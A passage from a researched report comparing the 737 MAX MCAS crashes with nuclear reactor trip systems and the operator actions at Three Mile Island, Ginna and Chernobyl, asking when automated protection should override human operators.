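Flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on the morning of 29 October with 189 people aboard. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Lion Air had not bought it, though about 20% of airlines had.

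The times below come from KNKT's account and are in UTC, seven hours behind Jakarta.

| Time | Stabiliser | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:22:33 | 6.1 to 3.8 units | Flaps reach "up"; automatic nose-down trim runs for about 10 seconds |
| 23:22:48 | 4.4 units | Crew has put the flaps out again, so MCAS cannot act |
| 23:25:27 | About 6 units | Flaps are up again and MCAS resumes |
| 23:25:27–23:30:45 | Between about 4.5 and 6.3 units | MCAS acts 21 times; captain trims back each time |
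| 23:30:48 | About 5 units | Captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 23:31:00 | 5.4 to 3.4 units | MCAS acts for 8 seconds; first officer trims for 1 |
| 23:31:15 | 2.9 units | MCAS acts for 3 seconds; first officer pulls with 65 lb and trims for 5 seconds |
| 23:31:27 | 1.3 units | MCAS acts for 8 seconds; first officer pulls with 82 lb and trims for 2 seconds |
| 23:31:43 | 0.3 units | MCAS acts for 4 seconds; first officer pulls with 93 lb |
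| 23:31:54 | | Flight data recording ends |

Extending the flaps stopped MCAS for two and a half minutes, but the crew had no way of knowing why, and they later retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion. The captain then kept the aircraft under control for over five minutes by overriding MCAS with the trim switches.

The first officer spent much of this time on the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He had been told at 23:24:05 to use it and took more than a minute to find it. The checklist addressed the faulty speed readings but contained no steps for stopping the trim. The air traffic controller gave the crew a series of new headings while the first officer was reading.

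KNKT's narrative records no warning from the captain about the trim when he handed control to the first officer. In the last minute, MCAS ran for at least 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed against it for about 10. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging altitudes with the controller, replied that it was okay. Everyone aboard died when the aircraft hit the sea.

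The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed a crew would respond correctly to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had never included MCAS activating repeatedly.

### Ethiopian 302

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines of the danger and directed pilots to use the cut-out switches. The FAA's emergency directive noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before using the switches.

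Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5° seconds after lift-off, while the right sensor showed about 15°. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, which kept MCAS inactive. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds, as the flaps were coming up.

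| Time (UTC) | Stabiliser | True-side airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | 4.6 to 2.1 units | 267 knots | First MCAS command, 9 seconds |
| 05:40:14 | 2.3 units | | Captain trims for 2 seconds |
| 05:40:22 | | | Second command; captain stops it after about 7 seconds and trims for 9 |
| 05:40:38 | 2.3 units | 332 knots | Crew uses the cut-out switches, 1,500 feet above the airfield |
| 05:40:43 | 2.3 units | | Third command; stabiliser does not move |
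| 05:41:54 | About 2.3 units | Over 340 knots | First officer reports that manual trim is not working |
| 05:43:11 | 2.3 units | About 367 knots | Two short electric trim inputs show that power is back on |
| 05:43:21 | 2.3 to 1.0 units | | Fourth command, 5 seconds |
| 05:43:44 | | 500 knots | Recording ends with the nose over 40° down |

"True-side" means the right-hand display, which had accurate data. The first officer suggested the cut-out switches, and the crew appears to have used them 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches worked as designed, but they left the stabiliser where MCAS's second command and the captain's partial correction had put it, about 2.5° too far nose-down for the speed.

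Both pilots now had to pull on their control columns. The nose rose when they pulled together and dropped when only one did. Over the next two and a half minutes they pulled with an average force of 94 lb. The engines stayed near take-off power because the false data had also stopped the flight management computer from sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which would normally have reduced thrust after take-off. The aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

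### The trim wheel

Investigators calculated that correcting the stabiliser would have taken 40 turns of the manual trim wheel, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. In their simulator tests, the wheel became harder to turn as speed and mis-trim increased, and it would not move at all above 220 knots with the stabiliser 2.5° or more out of trim. The forum post *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* includes a passage from the interim report saying that even at 220 knots, pilots could not complete one turn.

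The pilots made the trim wheel harder to turn by pulling back on the control column. Pulling the column raises the elevators, and the air then presses down on the tail, which loads the mechanism that the wheel moves. These loads grow roughly with the square of speed, so at 340 knots they would have been about 2.4 times as great as at 220. If the pilots relaxed their pull to unload the stabiliser, the nose would drop.

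Boeing's training manual warned that air loads "may require effort by both pilots" and that in extreme cases a crew might have to relieve the loads first, as quoted in The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations*. The manual gave no detailed guidance on how to do this. The method, which pilots call the roller coaster, is to pull the nose up, relax the pull, and wind the wheel while the aircraft sinks.

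Aviation Week had a crew try this in a simulator, starting at 10,000 feet and 250 knots with the stabiliser at 2 units. According to the forum thread *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots*, the crew recovered but lost 8,000 feet. Flight 302 was 1,500 feet above the airfield when its crew cut power to the electric trim, and rose no higher than about 6,200 feet above it before they restored power. This was only one trial from slightly different conditions, but Flight 302 was flying much faster, which would have made the trim wheel harder to move.

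Just before the power came back on, the captain said "put them up", and investigators heard a click like that of the cut-out switches. He then asked for the autopilot, which cannot engage while the switches are off. He may have wanted electric trim, the autopilot or both. The autopilot did not engage, and the two trim inputs were too short to move the stabiliser noticeably. MCAS acted again five seconds after the second input.

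More electric trim could have made a large difference. At the rate recorded on the Lion Air flight, correcting 2.5° would have taken between 12 and 13 seconds, if the motor could sustain that rate against the heavier loads. The captain could have done this before using the cut-out switches, or after restoring the power, since MCAS could not start a new command while he was trimming. This report cites no investigator who showed that this would have saved the flight.

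### Formal and usable authority

Boeing had given the crews formal authority over MCAS, meaning that they had a control that could stop it. Their usable authority was what they could do with that control in the time available, given what they knew, how hard they could pull and what else they had to do.

The crew of the flight to Jakarta had enough time and a good enough diagnosis to use the cut-out switches. On Flight 610 the switches were in the same place and would have worked at any time during the six minutes of repeated MCAS commands, but the crew did not diagnose the problem. The captain held the aircraft steady with the trim switches, though this took his continual attention, and the first officer did not keep it steady after taking over the controls.

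The Ethiopian crew did diagnose the problem and used the correct switches in well under a minute. By then, using their remaining authority required more strength than the two pilots could spare or more altitude than the aircraft had. Their task would have been easier if they had used the switches sooner or after more electric trim. Whether such a switch is adequate therefore depends on when it is used, and it can become nearly useless within half a minute.

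Classifying MCAS only by the switches that could disable it is therefore misleading. It was easier to disable than the Airbus protection on Lufthansa Flight 1829, but the pilots on that flight could stop the descent by pulling back on the stick. Pulling back did not stop MCAS, which made the pilot's task harder each time it activated.

### Where the investigators disagree

The Ethiopian investigators said the probable cause was "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs" from MCAS due to false angle-of-attack data, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. They also described MCAS's activation as unrecoverable.

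According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB objected that the Ethiopian report neglected human factors and the crew's inadequate responses. When the report appeared without the NTSB's comments, the agency took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). French investigators joined the criticism a few days later, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Neither agency disputed that MCAS had pushed the nose down.

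The two positions differ most over the word "unrecoverable." It fits the last 20 seconds well, but it is harder to defend for the moment before the crew cut power to the electric trim, when the captain's trim switches were working and the speed was lower. On the other hand, calling the crew's response inadequate can hide how much they had to do correctly while the stick shaker was rattling and the instruments disagreed.

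The agencies also disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and said that the Ethiopian investigators had left out the evidence it gave them. The Ethiopian report says that airport staff found no bird remains. The disagreement matters for maintenance and manufacturing, but much less for the design of MCAS, which should have tolerated the loss of one exposed sensor whatever the cause.

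Both sides have a point about the information pilots were given. The NTSB called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. The Ethiopian crew's use of the cut-out switches suggests that some of it had reached them. But knowing which switches to use did not prepare them for how little they could do with the manual trim wheel at 340 knots.

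### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, Flightradar24 notes. The FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of the trim movement as separate safety issues, and its earlier summary, FAA (2021), also lists how crews recognise and respond to a failure. Boeing describes a change for each of the first three:

- MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
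- It acts only once in response to a false angle of attack.
- Its movement has a maximum that pilots can always override with the column.

The sensor comparison would have kept MCAS off on both accident flights, where the readings differed by about 21° and by up to 59°. With only two sensors to compare, the computers have to disable MCAS when the readings disagree. Losing MCAS is acceptable because an aircraft needs it only in rare manoeuvres near the stall and can fly normally without it.

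Two sensors that fail in the same way would still pass the comparison, as two frozen ones did on the Lufthansa flight. In that case, the other changes would let MCAS push the nose down only once, and the pilot could hold the nose up by pulling back on the column, without identifying the fault or finding a switch. This brings MCAS close to the soft limits of the 777, and the crew no longer has to act within the first few seconds to keep its authority.

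Boeing also promised to make the sensor-disagreement alert work on every MAX, and revised its manuals and training. It kept the manual trim wheel. A crew whose stabiliser ran away for a reason other than MCAS could still face the same air loads. They would do best to trim electrically, if the motor responded, before cutting power to it.

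## How nuclear trip systems divide authority

The redesigned MCAS switches itself off when its sensors disagree. A reactor's protection system, by contrast, should usually trip the reactor if its instruments fail, because a missed trip is far worse than a needless one.

A trip enforces a hard limit. Operators can adjust the reactor's power as they see fit while temperature, pressure, coolant flow and other quantities stay within set boundaries. When one of these crosses its boundary, the trip system shuts the reactor down. In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges these systems against its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The document is mostly guidance for inspectors rather than law, so nearly every expectation in it is worded with "should".

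### From sensor to control rod

Pressurised water reactors, the most common type, keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. If a coolant pump fails in one, a typical trip system responds in five steps.

1. Four sensors measure the coolant flow. Each belongs to its own channel, with separate wiring and power.
2. Each channel compares its reading with a set point, say 90% of normal flow. Designers place the set point well short of the flow at which the fuel would be in danger, to allow for instrument error and for the time the rods take to fall.
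3. Logic circuits count the channels that have passed the set point. If at least two of the four have, the circuits send a trip signal.
4. The signal opens circuit breakers, which cut the current to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core.
5. The rods drop into the core under their own weight.

ONR wants such a system to measure the flow directly rather than infer it from the pump's power, because a pump can draw power while moving very little water. For the most important systems, it also wants different kinds of measurement that can detect the same fault. If all four flow channels failed to detect the pump failure, the coolant would heat up, and the temperature or pressure channels could trip the reactor slightly later. Lufthansa Flight 1829 had no such cross-check for its frozen vanes.

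Because the rods fall when the current stops, a power failure trips the reactor. Sensor wiring can also be designed so that a broken wire counts as a demand to trip. A working sensor sends a small current even when its reading is zero, so the system can detect a broken wire by the absence of current.

However, engineers can rarely make every failure safe. The regulator, ONR, accepts this in *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, and asks them to concentrate on the most likely failures. One example in the guide is a circuit that sends steady pulses while all is well and trips the reactor when the pulses stop. If a fault makes the circuit generate pulses by itself, the circuit looks healthy but will never trip the reactor, and only regular testing will find the fault.

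Once a trip begins, it runs to completion. The rods keep falling even if the flow recovers a moment later, and ONR says the system should not reset itself when the reading returns to normal. IEEE 603, the American standard for reactor safety systems, also requires a protective action to run to completion, after which an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. Airbus envelope protection, by contrast, has to give the pilot ordinary control again as soon as the aircraft is back inside its limits.

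### Why two out of four

Designers could let any single channel trip the reactor, or require all channels to agree. The first option causes more spurious trips, and the second causes more missed trips.

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to respond when it should, and a 1% chance of giving a false signal at a given moment when nothing is wrong. Real equipment should do much better, but round numbers make the comparison easier. If the channels fail independently, a two-out-of-four system misses a trip only when at least three of them fail:

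4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004.

It trips needlessly when at least two give false signals together:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006.

The same method gives the figures for other arrangements.

| Channels needed to trip | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
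| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

Adding a fourth channel to a two-out-of-three trip system doubles the chance of a spurious trip but makes a missed trip about 75 times less likely. It also lets technicians take one channel out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three system. ONR does not want them to remove a second channel, because that would leave a two-out-of-two system, in which a single failure can block the trip.

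The figure of 1 in 250,000 assumes that channels fail independently, but failures can share a cause, as they did with the Airbus vanes. If one channel failure in every hundred has a cause that also disables the other three, the chance of a missed trip from shared causes alone is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. That is 25 times the calculated figure, and adding a fifth or sixth channel of the same kind would hardly reduce it. ONR therefore says that a plant's owner should normally claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, or exceptionally one in 100,000, for a system without diverse equipment, however many channels it has.

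### Who may start protection and who may stop it

Under paragraph 404 of the 2014 principles, operators "cannot negate a correct safety system action, but can initiate safety system functions". They should also be able to take any other action needed to deal with a threat to safety.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps this wording under principle EDS.11. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR aims to publish the final version in December, according to its *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026). Until then the 2014 edition remains current.

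Either the operators or the automatic system can shut the reactor down, and neither can keep it running against the other. This amounts to one-out-of-two voting between people and machine, which, as the table shows, should produce few missed trips but more needless ones. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) gives a practical reason for letting operators start protection: they may recognise the need before instrument readings reach their set points. Operators also serve as a backup when the automatic system fails.

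### Salem

On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up at low power when the water level in one of its steam generators fell too far. The protection system detected this and sent a trip signal. Opening either of two breakers would have dropped the control rods, but both stayed closed. The operators realised that the reactor had not tripped and shut it down by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal.

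The manual trip worked because it used both of the devices that could open each breaker, while the automatic signal used only one. That first device was supposed to release the breaker when it lost power. The second was a coil that forced the breaker open when the manual switch sent it current. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traced the failure to the first device, whose electrical design was fail-safe but whose mechanism had stuck in both breakers.

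Salem's breakers had also failed three days earlier. The operators had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Because the manual trip worked and the rods fell, the staff did not notice that the automatic trip had failed, and they restarted the reactor with the same breakers. Under ONR's principles, displays should confirm directly both that a demand for protection has arisen and that the system has responded fully. Such displays might have exposed the fault the first time. The NRC later required plants with similar breakers to have the automatic signal operate the second device as well.

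The Salem incident is strong evidence that operators should have a way to start a trip, and that this manual trip should use different equipment from the automatic system, since a second button wired to the same stuck device would have been useless. It is weaker evidence that operators are a reliable backup, because the reactor was at low power and a trip after 30 seconds was soon enough. It doesn't show whether operators should be able to stop a trip, because nobody at Salem wanted to.

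### The 30-minute expectation

For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, ONR expects protection to start automatically and work without human help, so that a plant's safety does not depend on operators being that quick. Under the 2014 principles, no human action should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes after the safety system starts. In the 2026 draft, the time instead runs "from the fault, unless appropriately justified".

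The starting point matters when a fault takes time to detect. Suppose a leak takes ten minutes to set off an alarm. ONR's guide on early initiation counts the 30 minutes from when the control room receives the indication, so a designer could not rely on the operators until 40 minutes after the leak began. The draft counts from the fault, so the designer could rely on them after 30 minutes, when they would have had only 20 to work out what was happening. This change would bring ONR into line with the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which also counts from the initiating event.

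ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design rule and says it does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. The rule makes owners build large enough automatic systems, for instance with enough cooling water that nobody has to add more early on. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes at the start of an emergency, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation.

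The rule limits what designers may rely on. Operators may still act during the first half hour, and at Salem they would have been free to act at once. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver already at the controls who gets an unmistakable alarm and only has to stop the crane can reasonably respond much sooner.

Aircraft designers can't promise a crew 30 minutes to respond, but the nuclear approach suggests a useful test for any shorter time. The signal should be clear, the action simple and the crew free of competing tasks. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, but none of these conditions held on the Lion Air flight.

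### Who decides what is "correct"

The rule protects only a "correct" safety system action, and "correct" can be read in at least two ways: the system responded to its readings as its designers intended, or the readings were true and the plant needed the action. When frozen sensors caused the Airbus protection to put Lufthansa Flight 1829 into a dive, its action was correct in the first sense but badly wrong in the second.

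ONR's early-initiation guide is close to the first reading. During the first 30 minutes, operators should not be able to disable or moderate a functioning system "so long as a protection signal continues to demand" its operation. This restriction applies even if an operator believes the signal is false.

In practice, the designers decide what is correct when they choose the measurements and set points, years in advance. The operators on duty can see things the designers never considered, but they do not get to decide during those first 30 minutes. Investigators may decide again afterwards, with the recordings and no time pressure.

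ONR makes one exception. If the system fails to operate properly, or operates without achieving what it should, nothing should prevent operators from stepping in to restore it or to bring the plant to a safe state. This works well when the system does too little, as at Salem, where the failure was easy to recognise. It helps less when the system does too much, because a needless response to a false signal can look exactly like a necessary one.

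WENRA requires designers to "minimize the likelihood" that operators could defeat protection in normal operation and in foreseeable disturbances, which is weaker than ONR's "cannot". It also requires that, in the accidents a plant is designed to withstand, the protection system must not prevent operators from taking necessary "correct actions". ONR's rule therefore protects the system's correct actions, and WENRA's also protects the operators'. Neither rule settles which should prevail when the operators' judgment of the correct action conflicts with the system's action. ONR endorses WENRA's requirements as good practice and quotes this one in its own guides, so British inspectors have to apply both rules together. The 2026 draft still uses the word "correct" in EDS.11 without explaining it.

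### Why a trip is easier to make hard

The stakes explain why regulators can tolerate this uncertainty for a trip. Let S be the cost of a needless protective action, D the cost of blocking a necessary one, and q the probability that the action is necessary. Blocking it makes sense only if qD is less than (1 − q)S, which means

q < S/(S + D).

If a damaged core is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless trip, an operator should block the trip only when the chance that it is needed is below 1 in 10,001. Hardly anyone could be that sure in the first minute of an emergency, so a hard limit takes away an option that operators should almost never use. Near the ground, a needless nose-down command in an aircraft can do as much harm as blocking a needed one, so a pilot who thinks the command is more likely wrong than right has good reason to resist it. These ratios are illustrative, but the true ratios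 for reactors and aircraft probably differ just as sharply.

S is small for a reactor because a trip brings it close to a safe state. A trip is a single decision in one direction, and inserting all the rods does not harm the reactor. An aircraft must keep flying, so its protection system has to set a suitable angle of attack many times a second as conditions change, and then hand control back.

A trip system can also be separate from the equipment that runs the plant. ONR compares a safety system to the net under a tightrope walker, which could be removed without affecting the walk. It prefers safety systems that have no other function and are as simple as possible. Airbus could not build its envelope protection this way, because the computers that enforce the limits also handle ordinary flying. As a result, a flaw in the protection was able to upset Qantas Flight 72 during normal cruise.

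### What spurious trips cost

Needless trips still have drawbacks, including for safety. ONR points out that frequent false trips mean more restarts, which are riskier than steady running. They also put operators under pressure to restart the plant before anyone has fully dealt with the fault, and make them less inclined to believe that the next trip is genuine. That doubt matters for a rule that depends on operators respecting automatic actions they may not understand.

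Unplanned automatic trips have become much rarer. The World Association of Nuclear Operators counted nearly two per 7,000 hours of reactor operation (roughly a year's running) in 1990, and about 0.5 in the 2010s. The count includes trips the plant needed, so spurious trips are rarer still. At 0.5 trips a year, a reactor would trip about 15 times in 30 years, and with five or six crews sharing the shifts, an operator might be on duty for only two or three of them. Few operators will lose faith in the system because of false alarms, but most will have little experience of trips outside a simulator.

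### The limit on cooling

The comparison with aircraft is also weaker after the rods have dropped. A tripped reactor still produces decay heat, so it stays safe only while something cools it. The trip also stops the plant from generating electricity, so its pumps then need power from the grid or standby generators. Under the 2014 principles, keeping the reactor safe should not, where practicable, depend on energy from outside the safety system. Under the 2026 draft, designers need only minimise that dependence.

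Cooling systems can do harm by acting when they should not, which makes S larger. Too little water lets the fuel overheat, but too much can overfill the cooling circuit, so at some point a person has to be able to reduce the flow. ONR's advice on overrides reflects this difference between cooling and shutdown systems. Nobody should be able to override the systems that stop the chain reaction and keep it stopped. Operators may override a cooling system, but only when there is demonstrably no other way to avoid something worse.

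That condition is much more demanding for the operators than a trip, because they have to know the state of the core and predict what will happen to it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor tripped as designed, but the operators cut back the safety injection.

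## Operators against automatic protection at Three Mile Island, Ginna and Chernobyl

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when Unit 2 of the Pennsylvania plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.

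The valve was on top of the pressuriser, the tank of water and steam that keeps the circuit at high pressure. Operators learned to watch the water level in this tank (*an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened*, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979). If the level was high enough, they assumed the reactor had enough water.

TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by a campaign group, describes the first minutes. By 1 minute 45 seconds the steam generators had boiled dry because a blockage kept emergency water from reaching them. The coolant heated and expanded, which raised the level in the pressuriser. At two minutes the pressure dropped sharply, and two safety injection pumps started automatically, sending about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the circuit. The pressuriser level kept rising, so the operators concluded that the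 circuit had plenty of water and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. According to a legal filing by TMIA, the relief valve stayed open or leaked until about 6 a.m.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the injection was off or too weak for extended periods that day, which uncovered much of the core and severely damaged it. At 100 gallons a minute instead of 1,000, the circuit received 54,000 fewer gallons each hour. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the injection alone, it would have prevented the core damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

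### Why cutting the water made sense

The leak was at the top of the pressuriser. A leak lower in the circuit would have made both the pressure and the pressuriser level fall. Here, as the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through the valve. The level reading was high because the pressuriser really was filling, but a high reading was no longer evidence that the reactor was full of water. The operators had no gauge that showed the water level in the reactor itself.

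They also feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. The steam in the pressuriser cushions changes in pressure. Without it, a little extra water or heat can raise the pressure steeply, because water hardly compresses. In ordinary operation, a crew that sees the pressuriser filling up is right to cut the flow of water.

Managers and engineers at the plant also had trouble analysing events, and people in government shared the confusion. Before the accident, people at various levels of the NRC had pointed out that relying on the pressuriser level could confuse operators, but the President's Commission found that the matter "fell between the cracks". The NRC had focused mostly on large breaks in the cooling circuit rather than small leaks like this one.

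A hard limit that kept the pumps running would very probably have saved the core. The commission's finding is close to direct evidence for this, because the conditions it describes would have existed if the crew had been unable to reduce the injection. The danger the operators feared was also smaller than usual, because surplus water could escape through the open valve.

However, ONR's guidance would stop operators from reducing the flow for only about the first 30 minutes, and the valve was open for about two hours. A crew that still believed the circuit was full could have cut the flow once the 30 minutes had passed. A limit tied to the coolant's temperature and pressure would have lasted longer, because together those readings showed that the water was hot enough to boil.

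### Ginna

On 25 January 1982 a thin tube burst in one of the two steam generators at Ginna, a pressurised water reactor in New York State. Reactor coolant flows inside these tubes and ordinary water boils outside them, so radioactive coolant leaked into the steam system, initially at about 760 gallons a minute.

Safety injection started automatically three minutes later. It kept the core covered but sustained the leak. Coolant flows out through a broken tube only while the pressure in the reactor circuit is higher than in the steam generator, and the injection pumps kept it higher. To end the leak, the crew had to cool the reactor, lower its pressure to match the damaged generator's, and stop the pumps. Mattson (1982), in *Clarification of a Step in Our Preliminary Evaluation of Operator Action*, notes that guidelines from Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, recommended lowering the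 pressure as soon as the initial cooling ended.

The times below come mainly from NRC's *Discussion of Report of Task Force on Evaluation of Ginna Event* (1982), the transcript of a briefing by the investigators. A separate NRC chronology gives 9:33 instead of 9:29 as the time the coolant pumps were stopped.

| Time (a.m. until noon) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:25 | Tube bursts |
| 9:28 | Reactor trips and safety injection starts |
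| 9:29 | Operators stop the reactor coolant pumps |
| 9:40 | Operators isolate the damaged steam generator |
| 10:07 | Operators begin lowering the pressure through the pressuriser's relief valve |
| About 10:10 | Relief valve sticks open on its fourth use; operators close a second valve to block it |
| About 10:19 | A safety valve on the damaged generator opens |
| 10:38 | Safety valve opens for the third time; operators stop the injection |
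| 11:19 | Operators restart one injection pump for a while; a safety valve opens again |
| Just before 12:30 p.m. | Safety valve appears to stop leaking |

According to the NRC's later analysis, *LER No. 244/82-003 and -005*, the crew stopped the injection at 10:38 to stop water escaping through the safety valve. The generator had overfilled and flooded its steam pipe, so the valve was releasing water as well as steam. About 18,300 gallons escaped in all.

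The core stayed cool throughout. The releases of iodine and radioactive gas did not exceed those assumed in the plant's design analysis, partly because the coolant happened to hold only a few per cent of the iodine that the plant's operating limits allowed.

### What delayed the crew

Tim Martin, who led the task force, told the NRC's commissioners that by the time the relief valve stuck open, the crew had met all the requirements for stopping the injection. He thought they would probably have stopped it then if the valve had closed. Instead the injection continued for about another 28 minutes. The task force estimated the leak during this period at about 400 gallons a minute. At that rate, roughly 11,000 more gallons leaked into the damaged generator.

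While the relief valve was open, the pressure fell and a steam bubble formed in the top of the reactor vessel. The injection then filled the pressuriser until the level reading went off the top of the scale. The crew faced much the same signs as the operators at Three Mile Island, with a full pressuriser, steam elsewhere in the circuit and a stuck-open relief valve.

Holahan, the engineer who led the review of how the plant responded, wrote in a memo, *Generic Recommendations* (1982), that the operators delayed stopping the injection because they feared enlarging the bubble. Michelson, in *Generic Concerns Associated with the Ginna Steam Generator Tube Rupture Event* (1982), added that they had no reliable indication of how much water was in the system. The lack of this measurement led the crew at Three Mile Island to inject too little water and the crew at Ginna to inject too much.

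By 1982 American crews were using criteria written after Three Mile Island to decide when to stop injection. None of the three NRC accounts attributes the delay to these criteria, and Martin's suggests that they would have let the crew stop at about 10:10. Michelson listed the criteria among the subjects to reassess, but he also credited some lessons from Three Mile Island with helping at Ginna. The crew's prompt blocking of the stuck relief valve is a likely example.

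The accident at Three Mile Island may have affected the timing less directly. Operators who had studied it had good reason to distrust a full pressuriser and to keep adding water while they knew there was steam in the reactor. That caution would have saved the core there, but at Ginna it prolonged the leak.

Holahan put more of the blame on a different rule, which required crews to stop the reactor coolant pumps when they suspected a small leak. Stopping the pumps left hot water almost still in the top of the vessel. It also took away the pressuriser's spray, so the crew had to lower the pressure with the relief valve, which then stuck. He thought that keeping the pumps running would probably have avoided all the complications. Westinghouse had developed the rule and the NRC had accepted it. Holahan said it had been a difficult issue for several years, but did not trace it to Three Mile Island.

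Restarting a coolant pump would have cooled the bubble and collapsed it. But the procedure required the crew to stop the injection and regain normal control of the pressuriser level first, and they did not want the bubble to grow in the meantime. Martin judged that the crew departed from their procedures where these did not fit the situation, and were right to do so. The operators insisted that they had followed the procedures. Martin understood them to mean that procedures were guidelines, and that moving from one to another to get around an obstacle still counted as following them.

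### When should a crew be able to stop injection?

A rule against ever stopping the injection would have made matters worse at Ginna. Water would have kept flowing through the broken tube and out of the safety valve, where the pumps could not have recovered it for reuse, and it would have carried radioactivity past the containment building. The accident itself provides good evidence for this, because the safety valve opened repeatedly while the injection continued, and a safety valve opened again after the crew restarted a pump at 11:19.

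A 30-minute restriction would not have caused this problem, because the crew was not ready to stop the injection until about 42 minutes after it began. But the restriction would have been too short for Three Mile Island.

A limit based on temperature and pressure could have suited both accidents, but only if the temperature was measured in the right place. At Ginna, thermometers in the top of the vessel showed water at its boiling point, while those at the core's exit showed that the core was cool. A limit based on readings from the top of the vessel would have kept the pumps running and the steam generator overfilling. One based on the core-exit readings would probably have let the Ginna crew stop the pumps, and would have kept water flowing at Three Mile Island, where the core was overheating. Nobody appears to have tested such a limit against both accidents.

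### The protections disabled at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a power surge destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine during a test of whether a turbine could briefly power the coolant pumps as it slowed down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the test plan included isolating the emergency cooling system so that it would not start needlessly.

Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna that August, stressing operators' violations of the safety rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), relied on this account in its first report. The revision of that report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992, INSAG-7), withdrew some of the accusations and shifted the emphasis towards the reactor's design.

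| What the operators did | Did it break the rules? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked emergency cooling | No, the chief engineer had approved it, though not for 11 hours at half power | INSAG believed not |
| Blocked the trip that follows the loss of both turbines | No, procedures required this at low power | The trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Left the steam drums' low-water protection at its lower setting | Technically, yes | No, the protection at that setting still worked |
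| Ran all eight coolant pumps | No, but the flow in some pumps appears to have exceeded the limit | It may have made the reactor less stable |
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | No, the first report was wrong about this | Yes, and INSAG thought a rule should have forbidden it |
| Withdrew too many control rods | Yes | Yes, far more than the first report had recognised |
| Began the test at 200 megawatts instead of 700 | Yes, they changed the test procedure without approval | Yes, the reactor was highly unstable |

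The first three rows cover the protections that the 1986 report described as disabled. In INSAG's revised view, none of them explains the accident. INSAG still criticised the operators for treating protection lightly, citing the hours they ran the reactor without emergency cooling.

Withdrawing the control rods mattered most, although it did not disable anything. The rules required the operators to keep a reserve equivalent to at least 15 standard rods inserted in the core. But xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up, so the operators had to pull rods out to keep the reactor running.

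With so few rods in the core, the reactor's power became extremely sensitive to steam. Water absorbs neutrons, and in this type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite blocks do most of the slowing of neutrons that sustains the chain reaction. If some of the water boils away, more neutrons are left to split uranium, so the power rises and more water boils.

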